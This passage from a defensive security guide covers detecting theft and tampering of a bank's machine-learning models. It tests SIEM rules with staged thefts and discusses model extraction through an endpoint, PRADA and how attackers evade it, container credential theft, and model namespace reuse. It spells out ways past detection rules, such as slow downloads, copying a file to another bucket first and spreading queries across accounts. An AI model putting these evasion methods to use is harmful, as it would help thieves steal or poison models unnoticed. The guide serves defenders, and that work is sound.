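|---|---|---|---|
| An edit breaks the rule's query | Found | Missed | Found |
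| The platform renames a field | Missed | Found | Found |
| Data events are off for one new bucket | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the job uses that bucket |
| Alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads | Missed | Missed | Found |

The new bucket is the worst case because everything else keeps working. The bank can find it by comparing the buckets in the table of model locations with the buckets whose data events reach the SIEM.

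### Ordinary work that should not raise an alert

The bank should also stage ordinary work and see which rules fire.

A model deployment is a good first test, because it can involve nearly the same actions as a theft. If the theft rule fires on it, the bank needs a narrow exclusion for the deployment role.

A retraining run tests more rules at once. It reads all 50,000 payment files, which tests the limits on copied data, then saves a new model, which tests the rule for writes to a model's location. The tester should run it once on schedule and once after a failure, because a job that restarts at 09:00 may fail a condition about running jobs that the scheduled 01:00 run met.

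To simulate a new employee, the tester creates a login with no history. On the first day, the tester uses it to browse the models, download one that the manager has assigned and start a training job. Some baseline rules will fire even when they work correctly. For example, detection.fyi's copy of Elastic's SageMaker rules includes one that fires when an account uses an execution role it hasn't used in the past seven days, so it will fire the first time a new employee uses any role. The rule's description calls a role "especially suspicious" if it has more privileges than the caller or belongs to a different AWS account. The bank could store the alert when the new employee uses her team's normal role and call an analyst when she uses a more powerful one.

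These staged runs can reveal an obvious problem, but there are too few of them to show that false alarms are rare. At the bank, a rule is usable only once it fires on no more than about 0.05% of innocent user-days. The bank can check for a rate that low by running the rule over past logs. If a month of logs covers 10,000 innocent user-days and the rule raises no alerts, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.03%. This estimate is optimistic because it treats user-days as independent, although the same people do similar work every day.

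### Events the theft needs and events the tool adds

A rule based on watching one tool may describe that tool better than it describes the attack. For each event in the rule, the bank can check whether a thief could steal the model without producing that event.

**GetBucketVersioning** is the event to question in the SageMaker theft rule, since a download shouldn't depend on it. A tester can confirm this in an afternoon:

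1. Steal the harmless model with MLOKit and save the log.
2. Give a second test login permission to look up the model and download its file, but not to read the bucket's versioning setting.
3. Download the same file with that login and AWS's own command-line tool.
4. Compare the two logs.

If the second download succeeds and its log has no GetBucketVersioning event, then a thief can steal files without triggering the event, and Hawkins's rule misses a thief who uses AWS's standard software. The tester should also look for failed requests, since CloudTrail records a denied attempt under the same event name.

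He should then repeat the download from S3's web page, because a browser may request the versioning setting when someone opens a bucket. If it does, the event distinguishes between types of software, and honest staff who use the web page will also trigger it.

Removing GetBucketVersioning from the four-event rule increases false alarms, because every extra condition excludes some innocent people, even one that has nothing to do with theft. The bank can measure the increase on last month's logs. As an invented example, suppose 14 people performed all four actions within 24 hours, 45 performed the other three, and six downloaded the file of a model they had looked up. Removing the event would roughly triple the false alarms, from 14 to 45. The stricter rule, which matches the model to its file, doesn't need the event and would raise only six. A bank with these results should switch to the stricter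 rule instead of trimming the old one.

Plerion's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* includes another script for the start-up script attack, which stops the notebook only if it is running. If the notebook is already stopped, the attack produces no StopNotebookInstance event, so Hawkins's rule, which requires all five events, doesn't fire even though the attacker hasn't tried to hide anything. The change to the lifecycle configuration is a better basis for a rule, because the attack can't work without it.

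### Thefts by someone who hasn't read the rule

The person who wrote a rule is a poor choice to test it because they know which actions it covers and will tend to perform them. The bank should find a colleague or an outside tester who hasn't read the rule, and give them a goal instead of a script, such as getting a copy of a specific model with a specific login within two weeks. The tester writes down what they did, and the bank looks at its alerts only after they have finished.

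Here are six thefts that such a tester might try against the stricter rule, with its 24-hour window and a check for ordinary downloads only:

| How he finds the file | Software | How he takes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | AWS command line | One download | Alert |
| Registry's packages | Python | One download, 20 hours later | Alert |
| Description of a training job | Python | Forty partial downloads | Alert |
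| List of models | AWS command line | One download, three days later | No alert |
| List of models | Web browser | Copy to another bucket, then download | No alert |
| Path in an old notebook | AWS command line | One download | No alert |

The missed attacks need different fixes. A week-long window catches the thief who works slowly, and adding CopyObject catches the thief who moved the file first. The thief who read the model's path in a notebook never looked the model up, so the bank has to test a different rule against that attack, such as the one for a first download of an unfamiliar model.

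The bank should therefore score its rules as a set as well as individually. A theft counts as caught if it triggers any useful alert other than the one for the tool's name.

Once the bank has repaired the rule, it adds the six thefts to the saved logs. They can still reveal mistakes in later edits, but the rule's author has now seen them all, so catching them again is weak evidence that the rule would catch other thefts. For a new estimate, the bank needs new simulated thefts from someone who hasn't seen the repairs.

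### How much ten passes can prove

Suppose a tester tries ten independent thefts and the rule catches all ten. The miss rate may still be well above zero. If the rule misses a share *m* of thefts, the chance that it catches ten in a row is:

chance = (1 − m)^10

A rule that misses 10% of thefts passes all ten tests 35% of the time, so a perfect score wouldn't be surprising. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5% and solve for *m*:

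m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten passes therefore leave room for a rule that misses about one theft in four. The limit falls slowly with more tests:

| Independent thefts, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

One miss in ten raises the limit to 39%.

The simulated thefts have to be independent. If the tester runs the same MLOKit command ten times, the rule will catch all ten or none, apart from chance differences in timing. The ten runs therefore count as one test, even if the tester changes the model's name or the time of day.

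Different testing tools may also be less independent than they look. Hawkins built a module in MLOKit to automate the start-up script attack, which he credits to Or Azarzar, who had carried it out by hand in SageMaker's web interface. If other tools copied the same published steps, testing a rule against three of them is closer to one test than to three independent ones.

By this measure, the public evidence for the X-Force Red rules is thin. Hawkins shows the results of four queries, three for SageMaker and one for Azure, and each found the account used in his own simulated attack. After one success in one test, a rule's miss rate could plausibly still be as high as 95%. He says he and his colleagues have also used these attacks in exercises for clients, but he doesn't report how often the clients' defenders noticed. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the rules.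 They may still be good rules, and many published rules come without even a demonstration that the query works.

The calculation also assumes that the tester's thefts resemble the ones intruders will try, and this is where a passed test is weakest. Suppose all ten of the tester's thefts began with a lookup, but 40% of real thieves already know where the file is. The rule misses every one of those. Even at the limit of 26% for the others, the overall miss rate could be as high as:

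0.40 + 0.60 × 0.26 ≈ 0.56

The bank doesn't know the 40% figure and can't learn it from more tests of the same type or from public tools. Hawkins and Thompson believe, without giving examples, that attackers are developing private toolkits for these platforms. Such a toolkit could follow any route its author chooses.

A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. If a tester with an ordinary login copies the fraud model and no alert arrives, a thief with the same access could also copy it undetected.

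The bank can get more from its results by grouping them by how the thief found the file:

| Route to the file | Thefts tested | Caught by the theft rule | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the model up first | 10 | 10 | Test again after the next change to the platform |
| Already knows the location | 5 | 0 | Test the first-seen rule and the bucket restriction |

The rule reliably detects attacks by one route but is useless against the other, which a single score of 10 out of 15 would not have shown. The next week of testing should therefore go to the rules that cover the second row.

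## What published rules cover and what they miss

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson reported a lack of public detection rules for MLOps platforms. By the end of 2026 a few existed, but vendors had published far more for hosted language models, which customers use through an API without holding the model's files.

### A count of rule titles

The table shows how many rule titles name each service in three vendors' collections. They are Elastic's *Prebuilt detection rules reference* as of 22 November 2026, Datadog's *OOTB Rules* ("out of the box") as of 25 November, and Splunk's cloud rules as of 2 December.

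| Collection | SageMaker | Azure Machine Learning | Vertex AI | MLflow | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Datadog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Splunk, cloud rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Datadog figures are minimums, because they cover only the categories from A to M. They also leave out three checks on Bedrock's settings.

From their titles, the 12 Vertex AI rules all appear to concern hosted models and agents. The titles refer to jailbreak prompts, safety filters and callers in many countries, but not to the model registry or training jobs. That leaves three rules for the platforms a bank would use to train its own models, all for SageMaker.

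None of the three rules looks for a copied or replaced model. Elastic's two look for unfamiliar execution roles and suspicious start-up scripts. Datadog's fires when someone creates many SageMaker notebooks in a short time, which seems more likely to reveal stolen computing power than a stolen model. The gap that Hawkins and Thompson described has therefore narrowed only slightly in these collections. Hawkins's nine queries still cover theft and poisoning more directly than anything the three vendors list by name.

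Counting titles can miss relevant rules. Elastic describes a companion rule for any change to a notebook's start-up script, but its list has no such title. Datadog's rule for denied Bedrock lookups also covers training jobs. Other products also have rules, such as Palo Alto Networks' alerts on changed datasets.

The count also leaves out rules for Microsoft Sentinel and rules written in Sigma, a format for sharing rules between SIEMs that has its own public collection. Both are worth searching before writing new rules for Azure. Searching the queries for table and event names, such as AmlModelsEvent or DescribeModelPackage, will find rules that don't name the platform in their titles.

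One likely reason for the imbalance is that a rule for a hosted service works for many customers without changes. For example, deleting a Bedrock guardrail (a filter on a model's output) produces much the same log entry at every company. A good rule for model theft needs a table of where each company keeps its models, which a vendor can't supply. Demand probably also matters. Elastic's list has 29 titles that begin with "Anthropic", the company behind the Claude models, and most of them cover ordinary administration such as logins, keys and exports.

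### General rules that do part of the job

The bank's models are files in cloud storage, for which vendors have written many rules. The table pairs steps in an attack with rules that don't mention machine learning.

| Step | Published rule | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a bucket to another account | Elastic's *AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account* | A list of the buckets that hold models and training data |
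| Copy files with DataSync, AWS's file-transfer service | Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via DataSync Task* | The transfers that the bank has approved |
| Copy files from Azure with AzCopy, Microsoft's command-line tool | Elastic's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* | The storage accounts that hold models |
| Read many files from Google's storage | Datadog's *Anomalous number of Google Cloud Storage Objects Accessed* | Separate baselines for training jobs and people |
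| Stop a bucket from keeping old versions | Splunk's *AWS Disable Bucket Versioning* | Higher priority for the buckets of models and datasets |
| Remove the review of code changes | Datadog's *GitHub PR review enforcement removed for main* | The repositories that hold training code |

A thief who copies the file with DataSync or bucket replication never downloads it himself, so a theft rule that requires a download by the same identity won't fire. But the request to set up either one is a management event, so the bank can catch it without paying for data events.

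The first addition is usually the most useful. Suppose the replication rule fires 12 times a month across the bank, and 11 of those alerts are for backups of ordinary documents. If the bank raises the priority of any alert involving the fraud model's bucket, an analyst can deal with that alert first.

The repository rules above, and others like them, have GitHub in their titles, but the intruder in Hawkins's scenario changed training code in Azure DevOps. A bank that uses Azure DevOps has to adapt the idea behind these rules to that product's log.

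Datadog also publishes checks on settings. Two of them report S3 buckets that don't log reads or writes of individual files, and a third does the same for Azure's blob storage. Missing logs of this kind are the most common reason a theft rule fails silently. A bank that runs nothing else from the list should run these checks, because they find a missing log before anyone needs it.

Publication is weak evidence that a rule works well. Datadog puts a "Beta" tag on rules it still wants to observe at scale before refining or dropping them. Splunk dates each rule, but all five of its Bedrock rules and most of its other cloud rules are dated 13 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit rather than separate reviews. The bank should test a borrowed rule by staging a theft, just as it would test its own.

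### Imitating a model through its endpoint

The storage rules can't detect query-based model extraction because its only trace is requests to the endpoint. Extracting a simple model can take very few requests.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models from BigML and from Amazon's machine-learning service of the time. Part of their method is ordinary algebra. Suppose the bank's fraud model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability *p*. With 30 inputs:

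log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b

The attacker chooses the inputs and sees *p*, so each answer gives one equation. There are 31 unknowns (30 weights and the constant *b*), so 31 well-chosen requests are enough to solve for them all, provided the endpoint returns exact probabilities. The bank's endpoint answers a million requests a day, so no volume rule will detect another 31.

An attacker needs more requests to extract a more complex model. Returning only the label, "fraud" or "honest", without probabilities also raises the number, but Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction could still work.

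**PRADA**, a detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, examines the pattern of the inputs instead of their number. It works in four steps:

1. For each new request, find the earlier requests from the same client that got the same answer from the model.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest of them.
3. Collect these distances and test whether they follow a bell curve.
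4. Raise an alert if they depart from it too far.

PRADA is based on the idea that ordinary inputs vary naturally, while an attacker often makes new inputs by shifting old ones in a regular way. Many of the distances between the attacker's inputs can then be almost equal, so their distribution has a spike instead of a bell shape. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all the earlier extraction attacks they tried, with no false positives.

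The result didn't hold for long. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues, including several of PRADA's inventors, concluded that a more realistic attacker could steal complex models and evade the known defences. For example, if an attacker sends real photographs to an image classifier, his inputs vary naturally, as ordinary users' inputs do. At the bank, a thief with a file of genuine payments could use them as queries.

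PRADA also analyzes each client separately. If an attacker spreads 60,000 requests over 300 accounts, each account sends only 200. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had traced large-scale copying of Claude's answers to thousands of fraudulent accounts. To find such a group, a company has to connect the accounts through something they share, such as a payment method, a network or the timing and wording of their requests.

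Several of Elastic's rule titles point to unusual request patterns on hosted services, including *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* and *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft*. A defender who searches for "model theft" will find the second rule, but its title suggests it covers a hosted service, so it doesn't replace a rule for Azure Machine Learning's storage.

The bank has an advantage over a company with a public API, because only its payment software should call the fraud endpoint. It can therefore use an integrity rule:

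```
for each request to the fraud endpoint:
    if the caller is not the payment software's role:
        raise an alert
    else if the request's payment ID does not match
            a payment that the bank is processing:
        raise an alert
```

The first condition needs only the endpoint's data events from CloudTrail. It would catch a thief using Moreau's login the first time he queried the model.

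The second condition catches a thief who has taken over the payment software's role. CloudTrail doesn't record the inputs, so the payment software or the model's own code has to log each payment ID. SageMaker can also save an endpoint's inputs and outputs to S3, where a detector like PRADA could analyze them. But the bank would then have another store of customers' financial records to protect as carefully as the training data.

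Matching each request to a payment works better than comparing daily totals. If the software retries 2,000 requests on a normal day, 31 extra requests won't stand out in the total, but each will lack a matching payment unless the thief reuses genuine IDs. The rule should therefore also limit how often the same ID can appear.

### Activity inside a running container

An audit log records requests to the cloud platform, but not what a program does on the machine where the model runs. An attack can finish on that machine before the log shows anything unusual.

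The best public example is the 86-second attack that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed from Azure Kubernetes Service.

| Time | What happened | How it looked in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A malicious package arrived in a container that was serving a model | A routine software installation |
| Not given | The container asked its machine's metadata service for cloud credentials | A routine request |
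| 86 seconds | The credentials left the cluster | Not described |

The attack used no known software flaw, and the attacker didn't have to break out of the container. Sharma and Sedai's account shows how fast such an attack can be, but it doesn't name the victim or mention an alert, so readers can't tell how long the defenders took to notice.

The bank's theft alert takes up to 21 minutes to arrive, almost 15 times as long as this attack takes. Running the rule more often would help only a little, because an analyst would still have to read the alert. The realistic aims are to block the connection automatically or to catch the thief when they use what they took.

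For the second aim, the bank already has a rule that alerts when someone uses a training role from outside the cloud network. It works just as well for the role behind an endpoint. Datadog publishes the same kind of rule for Google's cloud, *Google Compute Engine service account used outside of Google Cloud*. An intruder can avoid such rules by using the credentials from inside the container.

To see the attack itself, the bank needs a sensor that records programs and network connections in each container. A rule can then combine three events that mean little separately:

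```
for each software installation in a running container:
    if, within the next 10 minutes, the container
            requests cloud credentials
            and connects to an address that this service
            has not used in the last 90 days:
        raise an alert and block the connection
```

A container may install software and request credentials every time it starts, so the rule relies mainly on the new address to tell an attack from a normal start. Blocking could also stop a legitimate service, for example after a supplier changes its network. The bank should run the rule for a month before letting it block anything.

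Published rules cover the pieces separately. Elastic lists *Tool Installation Detected via Defend for Containers* and *Unusual Linux Process Calling the Metadata Service*. Splunk lists *Kubernetes newly seen TCP edge*, whose title suggests that it detects new network connections. No title in either list suggests a rule that combines all three. Such a rule would miss a thief who sends the credentials to a site the containers already use, such as a public code repository.

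After such an alert, replacing one password isn't enough. According to Sharma and Sedai, a single compromised container can expose three types of credentials:

- tokens for other services in the same cluster
- credentials for the build system and the stores of models and software
- the cloud identity that the container uses to call Azure

An analyst should treat all of the credentials as stolen and search each system's log for their use. The credentials for the model store matter most, because someone who has them could replace a model that many other containers will load.

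This approach depends on who runs the machines. The bank can install a sensor on its own Kubernetes cluster, but AWS controls the machine behind a managed SageMaker endpoint, so there the bank is largely limited to what its own container records and the network logs around it.

### Flaws that bypass the login

Most of the rules so far depend on the user identity in a log entry. If a flaw in the platform's software lets an intruder skip the login, that field may be blank or contain a made-up name, so a rule that groups events by user can't reliably group the intruder's events.

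In its 2024 research, JFrog listed the lack of a required login as one weakness of MLOps software. The risk is greatest for software the bank runs itself, such as an MLflow server, because the bank has to install each fix.

Vendors write rules for particular login flaws. Elastic's list includes one for the web-hosting software cPanel and another for Telnet, an old remote-login program, both for flaws with 2026 reference numbers. No title on the list names MLflow. Vendors usually publish a rule for a specific flaw only after someone has found and described the flaw.

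A more general rule compares two logs. The bank can put a login gateway in front of MLflow, so that every request passes through the gateway first and gets a random ID. Each genuine request then appears in both logs. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Request | Gateway's log | MLflow's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | Search the registry | s.lind, ID 7f20 | ID 7f20, successful |
| 02:31 | Download fraud-v7 | No entry | No ID, successful |

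The download at 02:31 reached MLflow without passing through the gateway. A successful request should never lack a matching gateway entry, so detection doesn't depend on which flaw or forgotten network route the intruder used. An invented ID won't match an entry either.

The comparison fails if the flaw is in the gateway, because the gateway's log may then show what looks like a normal login. It also fails if the intruder takes over the MLflow server and stops it from logging. The storage log partly covers this second case. If the server's role reads the fraud model from S3 and the gateway log has no request for that model, somebody may be using the server directly.

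The bank should also let only the gateway connect to the server and alert on any other attempt. Another Elastic rule, *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, applies a similar idea to Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. A defender can write such a rule with just a list of the machines that may connect, without knowledge of users or flaws.

Some flaws don't involve a login. Sharma and Sedai cite one in LangChain Core, a library for building applications on language models, that made the software accept an attacker's input as a trusted object. The intruder then acts under the application's own identity. To detect such attacks, the bank has to rely on the container's activity and the baseline for that identity.

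### Models altered before they arrive

Few companies train every model from scratch. The bank might download a language model to summarise customers' complaints, and someone could tamper with the model before the bank downloads it. The bank's logs would show a normal download.

In one version of the attack, someone else takes over a model's name. Model names on Hugging Face combine an account and a title, such as "smallbank-ai/complaints". If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the account name and upload a different model under the same title. Any script that still fetches the model by name will get the new one. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, called this "model namespace reuse" in 2025 and showed that it also affected model catalogues on Vertex AI and Azure.

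The same thing can happen inside a company's delivery system. In the incidents that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, an attacker used a stolen build-system identity to alter a model on its way to deployment and give it the same tag as the original. A tag is a label, like "latest" or "v3", that people can move from one file to another. The altered model was also signed with a legitimate credential, so the pipeline promoted it as usual.

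The bank can detect both by recording what it received as well as what it asked for:

```
for each model that a pipeline fetches:
    if the bank has approved this name and version before:
        if the hash is different from the approved one:
            do not load the model and raise an alert
    otherwise:
        hold the model until someone has reviewed it
```

Suppose a pipeline fetches version "main" of "smallbank-ai/complaints" every Monday. "Main" refers to the newest files, so each legitimate update changes the hash and stops the pipeline. The bank can avoid these false alarms by requesting a specific commit. Legitimate updates then arrive only when a colleague changes the commit in the code, so the bank should investigate if the hash changes but the commit doesn't.

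The alert should include the publisher's account and its creation date, if the site provides them. An account newer than the model the bank originally approved is strong evidence that the name has changed owners.

Published rules cover little of this problem. Elastic has *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered*, but this again covers only Bedrock. For models packaged in containers, Splunk lists *AWS ECR Container Upload Unknown User*, which covers uploads to AWS's container image store. It wouldn't catch an attacker who used the build system's normal identity, as in the incidents above.

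The first download remains the hardest case because the bank has no approved hash to compare with. It can check the publisher's signature and scan the file for code. Sharma and Sedai found that almost none of the production pipelines they analysed scanned model files before loading them, though they don't say how many they analysed. They add that Microsoft scans models on its own AI platform, but that most companies deploying custom models to Kubernetes don't get this scanning automatically. The bank therefore has to add a scan to its pipeline and send the result to the SIEM, along with an alert for any model that loads without being scanned. A scan won't detect weights that someone has trained to misjudge particular complaints, so the bank also has to test the model on examples of its own before approving the hash.
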